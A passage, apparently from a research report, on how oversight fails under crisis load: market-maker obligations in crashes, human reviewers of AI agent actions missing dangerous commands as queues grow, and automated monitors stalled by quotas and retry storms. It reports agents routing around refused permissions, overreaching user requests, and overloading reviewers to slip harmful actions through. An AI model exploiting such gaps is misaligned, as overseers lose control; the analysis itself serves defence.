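The regulation also covers conditions that are bad but not exceptional. For liquid shares, exchange-traded funds and the main equity derivatives, an exchange that matches orders continuously must offer incentives for quoting in "stressed market conditions", and these must take account of the additional risk. Incentives in normal conditions are optional. The exchange defines stress by short-term changes in price and volume, and must include the period when trading resumes after a volatility pause. The stress incentives are closer to paying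 for liquidity when it is scarce, but the regulation sets no minimum payment, and a firm that finds the incentive too small can ignore it and still meet the basic duty.

### How a firm can meet its target and miss the crash

Suppose an exchange measures presence over a period of $T$ minutes and requires a firm to be there for a share $p$ of it. A crash lasts $c$ minutes. If the firm has been present for the rest of the period, the least time it must spend in the market during the crash is

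$$\max\bigl(0,\; c-(1-p)T\bigr).$$

Continuous trading in Paris runs from 9:00 to 17:30, or 510 minutes, and the 95% rule lets a firm be absent for 25.5 of them. In Bellia and colleagues' data, a sharp fall in a share price lasted 9.5 minutes on average, and nine in ten lasted less than 20 minutes. A firm could miss any one of those shorter falls entirely and still report 95% presence. Over a day of the same length, London's 90% rule would allow 51 minutes of absence, and the European minimum would allow four and a quarter hours.

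| Required presence | Permitted absence in a 510-minute day | Required minutes in a 9.5-minute crash | Required minutes in a 40-minute crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 255 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 51 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 25.5 minutes | 0 | 14.5 |
| 99% | 5.1 minutes | 4.4 | 34.9 |

Even a 99% target would guarantee market makers' presence for less than half of the average drop. Measuring presence over longer periods allows longer absences. A 95% target averaged over a month of 21 trading days would allow nearly nine hours of absence, more than a full day's trading. The European rule avoids this by calculating presence for each day separately.

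A firm can do this without predicting the crash. Quoting in calm markets is profitable anyway, so it can save its permitted absence until prices start to fall. London's rules explicitly let the market maker choose when to use its 10%. In Paris the firm might not have had to stop quoting, since the 95% test counted quotes at any price and it could lower its bids.

### Evidence from ordinary markets

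Despite these loopholes, even weak obligations seem to do some good. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) measures their effect using two unrelated technical faults in the week of 6 July 2015, each of which stopped trading on one American exchange while all the others stayed open. Liquidity fell across the market when the NYSE stopped and its designated market makers could not trade there, but did not change when the other exchange, which had only voluntary liquidity providers, stopped.

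The SEC (2016) reports that the NYSE suspended trading at 11:32 a.m. on 8 July. Between 11:24 and 11:43, the average spread on NYSE-listed shares rose from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points, or 47%, while spreads on shares listed on Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival, rose only modestly. The average amount on offer at the best prices fell by about 20%. Spreads on NYSE-listed shares did not return to their earlier level until after the exchange reopened at 3:10 p.m.

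The missing market makers may not explain all of this. Bessembinder and colleagues point out that the NYSE is also where traders traditionally learn most about the value of its shares, and that some firms keep their computers beside its servers. Losing the whole exchange could widen spreads for those reasons. But they also report that Clark-Joseph and colleagues found wider spreads especially in shares where designated market makers had done more of the trading, as one would expect if the market makers mattered.

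Bessembinder and colleagues avoided the problem by using a cutoff in the NYSE contract. If a stock averaged fewer than a million shares traded a day in the previous month, its market maker had to be at the best price 15% of the time and earned a rebate of 0.35 cents for each share traded against its quotes. Above a million, the requirement was 10% and the rebate 0.30 cents. Stocks just below the cutoff should be much like stocks just above it, so a sudden difference in liquidity there probably comes from the contract. They studied 756 companies that crossed the cutoff at least once between September 2009 and December 2013.

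Under the stronger contract, the quoted spread was 0.94 basis points narrower, against an average of ten or eleven. More shares were on offer at the best prices, and a larger share of trades beat the quoted prices. The researchers estimated that this saved a typical company near the line about $817,000 a year in trading costs. The extra rebate was worth only about 0.13 basis points, so market makers were not just passing it on. When the researchers repeated the test at 500,000 and 1.5 million shares, where the contract does not change, they found no significant effect.

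Such a small change had a surprisingly large effect, especially since the NYSE rule, as Bessembinder and colleagues noted in a 2017 draft, neither set a minimum size nor required anyone to improve on the best price. Most of the improvement came on other exchanges. They attribute this to voluntary traders elsewhere quoting more generously when they know they can sell unwanted shares to the designated market maker. If they are right, a small duty can have a large effect by making other people more willing to trade, but voluntary traders also have reason to pull back when the designated market maker does, because they can no longer rely on selling to it.

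The study can't show whether the market makers were responding to the obligation or the rebate, because both change at the same threshold.

*Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making* (Anand and Venkataraman, 2016) uses Toronto exchange records that identify traders to study voluntary market makers. It found that they cut back at the same time when conditions were unfavourable, both within a share and across shares. The designated market maker eased the resulting periodic shortages of liquidity. However, participation and profits were higher when volatility was higher, contrary to what regulators tend to assume. This fits the finding that the price of liquidity rises with volatility. Market makers can do very well on a volatile day if the price keeps returning to its earlier level, but a steady fall is more dangerous.

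In a small study, Benos and Wetherilt compared how a group of designated market makers traded six liquid shares in a calm week and a volatile one. In the volatile week, the group's profits and losses swung much more widely, its trades were smaller, and trades against its quotes made up a smaller share of the market. It also traded against other people's quotes more often, apparently to reduce its inventory. Still, it stayed in the market and kept supplying liquidity. One group and two weeks are limited evidence, but a partial retreat is roughly what the incentives would predict.

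### Who buys when many shares fall at once

Bellia and colleagues studied the minutes in which prices fell. They had every order for shares in 37 of the largest French companies on the Paris exchange in 2013, labeled to show which came from designated market makers. The market makers were all high-speed traders, some at specialist trading firms and some at investment banks.

To find the falls, they divided an estimate of a share's current price trend by an estimate of its volatility. In a normal market the ratio stays small, because prices move up and down without getting far. A ratio below about −4.9 indicated a fall too steady to be ordinary noise. This method picks up slides that a search for sudden jumps would miss. On 25 June 2013, for example, the engineering company Technip lost 2.35% in 15 minutes around noon. Its biggest ten-second fall that day was only 0.25%, and it came more than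 an hour before the slide.

The search found 148 falls, averaging 1.35%. Of these, 121 involved only one share or a handful. The other 27 came on two days, with the shares of 14 of the companies falling together on 17 April and 13 on 3 September. The French government had announced budget cuts on 17 April, but the researchers knew of no significant news on 3 September.

They then measured how much each group of traders bought and sold in every ten-second interval. In the isolated falls, the banks' designated market makers were net buyers throughout, as their role would suggest, and the specialist firms helped a little. In the market-wide falls, however, the specialist firms became net sellers in the middle of the fall, and the banks' market makers did so in the last third. Some of the banks' selling was aggressive, meaning that they accepted existing offers to buy instead of waiting for someone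 to accept their offers to sell. At every stage of these falls, the buyers were slower traders with no market-making contract.

Financial incentives explain much of this. In an average isolated fall, the banks' market makers together lost about €2,800 by buying and earned about €25 in rebates for it. Even if they had bought everything anyone sold, the rebates would have averaged only about €160. In market-wide falls, they switched to selling and made money, mainly at the expense of the slower traders.

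The losses were small relative to the whole business, however. Over 121 isolated falls, €2,800 each adds up to about €340,000, while the banks' market makers made a gross profit of about €5.5 million that year. They could afford to stay in the market during the falls, but they earned that profit whether they stayed or not, so it gave them no incentive to stay.

Another comparison in the study casts doubt on whether better-behaved market makers would have stopped the falls. The researchers looked for moments when selling was just as heavy but no sharp fall followed. Designated market makers were often selling then too. The main difference was that slower traders bought much more. As in the Flash Crash, the outcome depended on whether people willing to hold the shares were buying.

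The finding for market-wide falls also rests on less evidence than the count of 27 events suggests. Shares that fall together on the same afternoon are responding to the same thing, so the 27 events amount to only two observations of market-wide stress. The data also combine all the market makers in each group, and some firms may have bought throughout. The result is more credible because an earlier study by Brogaard and others, which defined extreme price movements differently, found the same switch among high-speed traders in general. They supplied liquidity when one share moved sharply and consumed it when several did.

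The published paper is more cautious than its drafts. The summary of the 2020 draft, *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, says that high-speed traders consume liquidity in flash crashes even when the exchange pays them to supply it. The summary of a 2022 version says the same of designated market makers. The published paper limits the claim to price falls that affect several shares.

### Whether the findings conflict

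The studies look contradictory if each is an answer to the question "do designated market makers help?" They measured different things in different conditions.

| Study | Market | Conditions | Outcome measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark-Joseph and colleagues | United States, July 2015 | Technical halts | Market-wide liquidity | Fell when designated market makers were absent |
| Bessembinder and colleagues | New York, 2009–2013 | Mostly ordinary days | Spreads, depth, prices of trades | Better under the stronger contract |
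| Anand and Venkataraman | Toronto | Good and bad trading conditions | Participation by market makers | Designated market makers soften a joint retreat |
| Bellia and colleagues | Paris, 2013 | Falls lasting minutes | Net buying and selling | Bought in isolated falls, sold in market-wide ones |

In the halts of July 2015, a fault at the exchange removed the designated market makers. This makes the comparison cleaner, because their absence was not a response to falling prices. But the halts show only what a market loses without them, not whether the same firms would have stayed in a panic. The New York contract study has a similar limitation. Its period includes 6 May 2010, but one afternoon has little influence on results averaged over more than four years.

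Whether a market maker appears to help in a crash also depends on which outcome a study measures. A firm can quote a narrow spread while being a heavy net seller, if it sells more to other traders' bids than it buys through its own. It would look helpful in a study of spreads but harmful in a study of net trading. The Paris contract regulated quotes, not the firm's overall position, so market makers who sold through the falls on 17 April and 3 September may well have met all their obligations under it.

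The results are reasonably consistent if contracts of this kind make markets more liquid on most days and in moderate stress, but do little to keep firms in the market during a market-wide fall. That conclusion applies only to weak contracts. Bellia and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on the European rules, since Paris already had binding agreements in 2013 and they did not prevent sharp falls. This is fair for the presence duty, but the 2013 contract did not reward firms for staying in stressed conditions. The European regulation now requires exchanges to offer such a reward, and the Paris data can't show whether it works.

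The exchanges' own comparisons don't settle the question either. The NYSE says that spreads on its shares widen by 53.6 basis points on very volatile days, compared with 77 for Nasdaq-listed shares, and credits its market makers. Nasdaq does not assign a designated market maker to each share. Its economists found that in mid-March 2020 spreads were up to 25% narrower on large Nasdaq companies than on NYSE ones, and that Nasdaq's advantage grew as markets became more stressed, according to figures published by Markets Media. These findings could both be true, since the NYSE measured how much spreads widen and Nasdaq measured how wide they are. The two exchanges also list different companies, and each has a commercial interest in the comparison.

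### The dispute over stricter duties

The case for stricter duties rests on the fact that a liquid market benefits many people who don't pay for it. Benos and Wetherilt argue that each additional trader makes a market more attractive to others, and that accurate prices are useful even to people who never trade. Market makers collect only part of this value, so without obligations they will supply too little liquidity, and the shortfall matters most in a crisis. If an exchange gives some firms lower fees or better information, it is reasonable to ask them to keep trading in a crisis in return, because otherwise the public supports those advantages without getting liquidity when it most needs it.

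Critics reply that the privileges no longer compensate firms for substantial duties. Fast traders without duties compete for the business on good days but leave the designated firms to carry the losses on bad ones. Dolgopolov cites the joint advisory committee that American regulators set up after the Flash Crash, which concluded that competition had eliminated much of the profit in formal market making and, with it, the exchanges' ability to impose significant duties. If an exchange makes the contract stricter anyway, firms may give up the role and trade without obligations.

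Supporters can answer that market makers should therefore be paid more. The exchange could give designated market makers priority over other orders at the same price, or the companies whose shares they trade could contribute, as some do in Sweden and Norway. According to Bessembinder and colleagues, firms in Stockholm paid their market makers only about $3,000 a month on average and got substantially better liquidity. But those payments were mostly for improving trading in thinly traded shares. A promise to keep buying in a market-wide crash would cost more, and nobody knows how much more because exchanges have rarely tried to pay for such a promise.

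Critics also complain that somebody has to pay for this protection in calm times. A market maker that must hold extra capital for a crash that comes once a decade will recover the cost through wider spreads or higher fees every day. For modest duties, the New York evidence is a good reply, since spreads narrowed by several times the cost of the extra rebate. *Market Liquidity and Competition Among Designated Market Makers* (2025) also found that changes to the contracts in Paris significantly reduced spreads, most of all in shares where competition among designated market makers increased most. These findings shouldn't be extended to strict duties, because the benefit of having a market maker at the best price a little more often is hardly any guide to the cost of making it buy through a crash.

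There is also disagreement about whether market makers should buy at all. Most of the falls in Paris left prices permanently lower, which suggests that the first sellers had information others lacked. A market maker who bought from them would have lost money to them and delayed the price's move to its proper level. But part of each fall was excessive. After the market-wide falls, prices recovered about 0.78 percentage points on average, roughly a third of what they had lost. A duty to slow a fall is easier to defend than a duty to stop it, because slowing it gives other investors time to decide whether the new price is right.

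The hardest objection for supporters is that no contract can keep a firm in the market when its losses from staying exceed the penalty for leaving. Losses in the isolated Paris falls were not nearly that large. Losing a market-making contract would probably have cost the banks more than €2,800, even though they could have kept some of their profits by trading without one. The threat of dismissal might have been enough if leaving during a fall had been a breach, but it usually wasn't, because presence was measured as an average. Better measurement would therefore solve part of the problem before penalties had to be raised.

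In a severe crash the objection is much stronger, since a firm facing ruin has little reason to worry about its fee discounts, and forcing it to buy until it fails would leave the market without it the next day. According to Benos and Wetherilt, this is why exchanges rarely require firm quotes at all times. New York's specialists had stricter duties than today's market makers, and even they had committed much of their capital by midday in the October 1987 crash. For such crashes, Benos and Wetherilt recommend other tools alongside the obligations, such as price limits and trading halts, which don't depend on anyone's willingness or ability to buy.

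## Human reviewers when cases arrive too fast to check

Suppose each of the four hundred proposals waiting for the two administrators takes five minutes to check. If they check every one properly, they will finish in 16 hours and 40 minutes, and many of their decisions will come too late to matter. If they clear the list in ten minutes, they will have three seconds for each proposal, which is too short for any useful check. Most overloaded reviewers fall between these extremes, and reducing the delay tends to make their decisions worse.

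### How long cases wait

In 1917 the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published formulas for how long telephone callers wait for a free line. Besanson applies one of them, now called Erlang C, to escalations. Let $\lambda$ be the number of cases arriving per hour, $c$ the number of reviewers and $\mu$ the number of cases each can handle in an hour. Then $a=\lambda/\mu$ is the number of reviewers the work would keep fully busy, and $\rho=\lambda/(c\mu)$ is utilisation. The probability that a new case has to wait is

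$$P_{\text{wait}}=\frac{B}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+B},\qquad B=\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

and the average wait, counting the cases that don't wait at all, is

$$W=\frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu-\lambda}.$$

Each term in the sum is the relative weight of having exactly $k$ reviewers busy, and $B$ is the weight of having all of them busy. The denominator of $W$ is the team's spare capacity.

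Five reviewers who each need five minutes a case can together handle 60 cases an hour. If 45 arrive each hour, $a$ is 3.75, the sum is 28.8 and $B$ is 24.7. The chance that a case has to wait is 24.7/(28.8 + 24.7), or 46%. Dividing that by the spare capacity of 15 cases an hour gives an average wait of 1.8 minutes. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, and then of adding a sixth reviewer during a surge.

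| Situation | Cases per hour | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: five reviewers, five minutes a case | 45 | 75% | 46% | 1.8 minutes |
| Each case takes six minutes | 45 | 90% | 76% | 9.1 minutes |
| One reviewer is missing | 45 | 94% | 87% | 17.3 minutes |
| Surge | 57 | 95% | 88% | 17.6 minutes |
| Slightly larger surge | 59 | 98% | 96% | 57.5 minutes |
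| Surge to 57, with a sixth reviewer | 57 | 79% | 50% | 2.0 minutes |

Adding about a quarter more cases makes the average wait nearly ten times as long, and adding another two cases an hour triples it again. Waits grow this quickly because cases arrive in clumps. If ten extra cases build up by chance, a team that can handle 15 more cases an hour than it usually receives clears them in 40 minutes. A team that can handle only three more needs over three hours, and by then another clump has probably arrived.

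At 66 cases an hour the formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles. The backlog grows by six cases every hour. After three hours it reaches 18 cases, and a new case waits about 18 minutes for review. When arrivals drop back to 45 an hour, the team needs another 72 minutes to clear the backlog.

Besanson's test compares the average wait with the time in which an action can still be undone. For the purchasing agent, whose orders lapse after 600 seconds, the team passes comfortably at 45 cases an hour and fails at 57. But the test is lenient because it ignores the time the review takes and the cases that wait longer than average. If review times vary as much as the formula assumes, about 23% of decisions at 45 cases an hour come more than ten minutes after the case arrived, partly because one review in seven takes more than ten minutes by itself. At 57 an hour, about 69% are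 late. These figures assume that reviewers work through every case in turn. Besanson's design refuses orders when their time is up, which shortens the queue for the others but leaves the refused orders without a human decision.

If an action is on hold until somebody approves it, though, what matters is how long it can safely be postponed. A service that will run out of memory in an hour can wait 17 minutes for permission to restart, but blocking an intruder who is copying files probably can't wait that long. For actions that have already gone ahead, what matters is how long they can still be undone. Some, such as deleting the only copy of a log, can't be undone at all, so they have to be reviewed beforehand.

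### Why a crisis is worse than the formula suggests

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. In a crisis, one fault can set off dozens of agents in the same minute, so cases cluster far more than they would by chance. But the 17.6 minutes is a long-run average that an empty queue takes many hours to reach, so a surge to 57 cases that lasted only an hour would do far less damage than the table implies.

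The formula also treats the number of cases as fixed, although the reviewers' own decisions can add to it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people checking drafts made by AI, where an error the reviewer misses can return later as more work. Refusals can also add work. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If every refusal produces another attempt that needs approval, a careful reviewer ends up with a longer queue than a careless one.

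The agent's behaviour therefore affects how many reviewers are needed. Besanson argues that an agent that plans with the rules in mind will propose fewer actions that need a person, and that halving escalations can help a saturated team more than hiring. In the example, halving the 57 cases an hour would cut the average wait to under 15 seconds, while adding a sixth reviewer would cut it to two minutes. The sixth reviewer would still solve most of the problem, and is easier to arrange than an agent that escalates less.

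Hiring looks less adequate over longer periods. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting easy. Naito's condition for real review is $V\times L\le C$, where $V$ is the number of items, $L$ the reviewer time each one needs and $C$ the time available. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the point at which it runs out by only 2.6 years. At that rate, a team that is 75% busy today and hires nobody would have no spare time in about 13 months. A company can choose how many agents it runs, so it has more control over $V$ than a patent office. But if it keeps adding agents without adding reviewers, it will enter its next crisis with less spare reviewer time than it had in the last one.

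### What happens to the quality of checks

Reviewers can always shorten a queue by spending less time on each case. With 66 cases an hour, the five reviewers would get back to 75% utilisation by cutting their time per case from five minutes to about three minutes and 25 seconds. Anyone monitoring only waiting times would think the team had coped and would not see that the reviews had become shorter.

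Naito cites evidence from patent offices on the effects of hurried review. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

The damage can be hard to see, because an organisation counts the errors its reviewers find. Suppose reviewers catch 8 of 10 dangerous actions on a normal day and 8 of 32 in a crisis. Their reports look the same, but the number they missed has risen from 2 to 24.

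When Anthropic tested human reviewers against its automated monitor, the reviewers blocked 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands overall. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

The testers and the monitor also tended to miss the same commands. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have caught about 16. Adding the testers as a second check on everything the monitor passed would have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%.

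These results have limits. Each tester saw one planted command, so the study can't show that any individual got worse. It compares people who saw the command early with other people who saw it late, and those who got through fifty prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also used the result to justify making its own monitor the default. The study measures what happens after many prompts, but it didn't make them arrive faster, so it leaves out the time pressure that a surge would add to a queue.

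Other evidence suggests that the 13.6% figure is not a fixed property of people. In ordinary use of Claude Code, users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that they read the plans.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got much better results from people with no software background. The 113 participants supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from the published figures, participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. An automated reviewer did no better. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, and more than a third of them deserved refusal, so participants had reason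 to stay alert. Spotting one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones is much harder.

Yan also tested whether asking people less often would help. One group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked. Fewer prompts did not make these people more careful with the ones that remained, at least over one short session.

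### Reviewers at work

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Their 11,429 reviews cover about seven months of 2025, long enough to show changes that experiments of an hour or so can't. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while written comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Delays and weaker checking therefore seem to have been developing at the same time.

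Reviewers may have approved more agent-written code because the agents got better. All four main agents in the study received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Their best evidence against this explanation is that approval tracked the reviewer's own experience much more closely than the calendar date, whereas better agents should have raised everyone's approvals at about the same time. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The evidence that workload was responsible is weaker. Reviews that took longer to arrive were not reliably more likely to end in approval, and the delays may partly reflect when the agents submitted their code.

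A smaller laboratory study gives some idea of how long a good check takes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The participants dealt with 28 of 71 such defects. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on repairs, so the difference overstates the extra time needed for checking alone. Still, five people could handle about 52 cases an hour at 5.8 minutes each, but only about 28 at 10.8 minutes. A team staffed for the quicker reviews may seem large enough only because it is missing problems.

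Asking reviewers whether they are coping won't reveal this. For 34 of the 43 missed defects with a usable rating, the participant was confident or very confident that the code met the requirements. Visible failures made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those eleven tasks, from six people, are too few to establish how fast alertness fades. If the pattern is real, a reviewer who has just found one dangerous action among many harmless ones may return to their usual level of alertness within a few approvals.

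Some people respond to the load by switching the check off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, for instance by showing a script's name but not what the script would do.

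A reviewer who approves everything meets the requirement for human review but is no use to the people relying on it. Similarly, a market maker can meet an obligation to quote by posting a stub quote, a price so far from the market that nobody would want to trade at it. The reviewer's failure is harder to spot, because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one, while anyone can see that a stub quote is absurd.

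### When more review makes the outcome worse

The usual response to a worrying situation is to send more cases to human reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a simple model in which this can backfire. Most queueing models leave out this possibility. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), for example, assumes that reviewers' accuracy is perfect and constant, and leaves fatigue under a growing backlog to future work.

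In Turan's model a reviewer has a capacity $C$. After $\ell$ cases, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr).$$

If $C$, the number of cases a reviewer can handle before reliability falls, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th case, 90% at the 30th and half at the 50th. Reliability falls to 20% by the 65th case and stays there. A program gives each proposed action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one sends the reviewer so many cases that the reviewer misses dangerous actions. Turan ran the model on 125 actions for coding agents, chosen to be difficult and labelled by hand.

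| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An extra escalation can reduce the number of dangerous cases a reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is on case 35, where reliability is 80%, and ten dangerous cases are still to come before reliability reaches its floor. Adding a case lowers the chance of catching each of those ten by two percentage points, an expected loss of 0.2 catches. If the added case is dangerous, the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching it, so sending it helps only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 25% (0.2 / 0.8). In this model, sending a case with a 10% chance of danger would do harm, even though the reviewer might think it well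 worth a look.

Turan simulated tired reviewers rather than testing real ones. Escalating everything does worse than escalating less because the model assumes that reviewers become less reliable, as Turan states, so this result isn't evidence that they do. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, although real ones take breaks and go home. Two-thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

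The result also depends on the order in which cases are reviewed. If a team could sort all the cases and review the riskiest first, adding low-risk cases at the end would not worsen the review of the ones that mattered. Sorting is possible when four hundred proposals are already in a queue, but it helps much less when cases arrive one at a time and each needs an answer within minutes.

These objections leave fairly modest conclusions. Checking harmless cases uses up reviewers' attention, and an escalation rule can't be judged without knowing how many reviewers will be available. The model doesn't provide a usable threshold, and even its best settings send most cases to a person. A company would need to measure its own reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest planting test cases among the real ones and limiting each reviewer's load. Someone who wants a harmful action approved can also overload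 reviewers deliberately, since a tired reviewer is more likely to approve it.

### YouTube without its moderators

YouTube's software normally flagged videos that might break the rules and sent them to people for assessment. In March 2020, the pandemic kept many of those reviewers away from their offices, and YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review. The company warned that the software would remove some videos that broke no rules, and that appeals would take longer.

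YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how the company let its software remove more videos instead of limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could check. Limiting removals would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. To soften the effect, it mostly did not issue strikes, the formal penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed.

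The figures below come from YouTube's reports, some as reported by TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter (2020). The two outlets give different totals for first-quarter removals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
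| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |

The software's accuracy in the second quarter is hard to judge from the reinstated videos, which were only 1.4% of all removals, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. They had less reason than usual to appeal, since most removals without human review carried no strike and, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the removed videos had never been viewed. YouTube also said that its reviewers clear millions of software-flagged videos in a normal quarter. If the software was removing videos like those in the spring of 2020, wrongful removals could have far outnumbered successful appeals. Nobody can work out from the published figures how many removals were wrongful.

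The success rate doubled even though about twice as many people appealed, which is better evidence that quality fell. For comparison, a later quarter in Google's *Transparency Report* shows 72,301 videos reinstated and 482,453 appealed, or about 15%. This share depends on who chooses to appeal as well as on how accurate the removals are, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

By September YouTube was bringing back more human moderators. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that relying on software had increased removals, and that a significant proportion of the removed videos broke no rules. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's report that the pandemic had "put offline" some of the 10,000 moderators. The company had said it was sending returning reviewers where they would have the most impact.

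YouTube got through those months partly by shifting human reviewers from flagged videos to disputed removals, which were far fewer. That worked because a wrongly removed video can be restored, and its owner will often notice and complain. Someone whose AI agent had an action blocked would complain in the same way. But appeals did not help YouTube find the harmful videos its software had missed, and when an overloaded reviewer approves a harmful AI action, there may be nobody to appeal until the damage is done.

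## Automated monitors and backup AI providers that fail together

An automated monitor doesn't get tired, unlike two administrators with four hundred proposals to read. But it needs computing power and a working connection, and a crisis can cut off either. Many monitors are language models that companies reach over the internet, often from the same few providers that supply the agents. A surge in demand or a fault at one provider can stop a monitor and sometimes its backup.

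### The path of a monitored request

Suppose one of the four hundred proposals is to restart an overloaded service, and the agent and its monitor both use an outside provider's models. The agent's software sends the provider a request with a key that identifies the customer. The provider checks the key and the customer's quota, a step called authorisation, before passing the request to the model, which proposes the restart. The software then sends the proposal to the monitor in a second request, which needs its own authorisation and has its own wait for a model. Depending on the monitor's verdict, the software carries out the restart, blocks it or escalates it.

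One action depends on two authorisations and two model calls. If each works 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, all four work 98% of the time, but they are unlikely to fail independently under load.

The software can't wait indefinitely for a monitor's verdict, so it sets a time limit. In Zhang and Wang's tests (*Cancellation Is Not Enough*, 2026), a small model typically finished its answer in 4.5 seconds under light traffic. After a surge of less than two minutes, requests waited in the queue past a two-minute limit. A monitor delayed this long may still reach correct verdicts, but the software will have stopped waiting for them.

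Quotas can block the monitor even when the provider has spare capacity. Suppose a company's agents and monitors share a limit of 1,000 requests a minute and normally use 900. A 30% surge raises that to 1,170, and the provider refuses 170 requests a minute, whether or not they are safety checks.

A company that runs its own models can avoid the quota but may put the agent and the monitor on the same chips. The monitor has to check each action the agent proposes, so a busy agent sends it more requests while leaving it less computing power. Reserving some chips for the monitor would prevent this, although they would sit partly idle on most days.

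### How retries prolong an overload

When a request times out, the software usually sends it again. According to Zhang and Wang, OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default, so one request can become three. If a proxy also makes up to three attempts for each request, a single check can produce nine requests. Retrying works well when a brief fault has hit one request, but in an overload it adds to the queue that is delaying everyone's requests.

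Zhang and Wang measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model running on one chip. Requests arrived at 60% of the model's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. The surge left a backlog equal to 182 seconds of work at full capacity (1.7 × 107). With 40% of capacity free afterwards, clearing it should have taken about 455 seconds. With retries switched off, normal service returned after 480 to 540 seconds.

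With retries on, each request could have up to four attempts of up to two minutes each. After the surge, demand returned to its normal 60% of capacity, but four attempts per request could raise the load to 240%. No request that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge received a complete answer. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure, one that continues after its trigger has gone. In the standard example in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), a server's queues stay full and the server does almost no useful work long after the original problem has ended.

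Stopping work on requests that the sender had abandoned did not, on its own, restore service in any of Zhang and Wang's runs, and only 12% to 38% of the requests that came after the surge got an answer. The queue seems to have held about two minutes of work, so a retry reached the front just as it was about to time out. Typically, the model started on it less than half a second before the deadline, then dropped it, and the next attempt went to the back of the queue. Requests that the model later dropped took up 79% to 85% of its work on reading prompts. The software's own counter missed between a third and a half of that work, so an operator relying on it would have thought the model was much less busy than it was.

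Two other remedies did restore service. A retry budget refused retries once they exceeded 10% of first attempts, but many requests from the surge never got an answer. With coalescing, the proxy attached each retry to the earlier attempt if the model was still working on it. Every request from the surge onwards got an answer, though some were late. Coalescing looks better for a monitor if the action is held until the verdict arrives, because a late verdict is still useful and a lost one leaves the action unchecked. Coalescing stopped working when the proxy cancelled abandoned attempts immediately, because retries then had nothing to attach to. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this.

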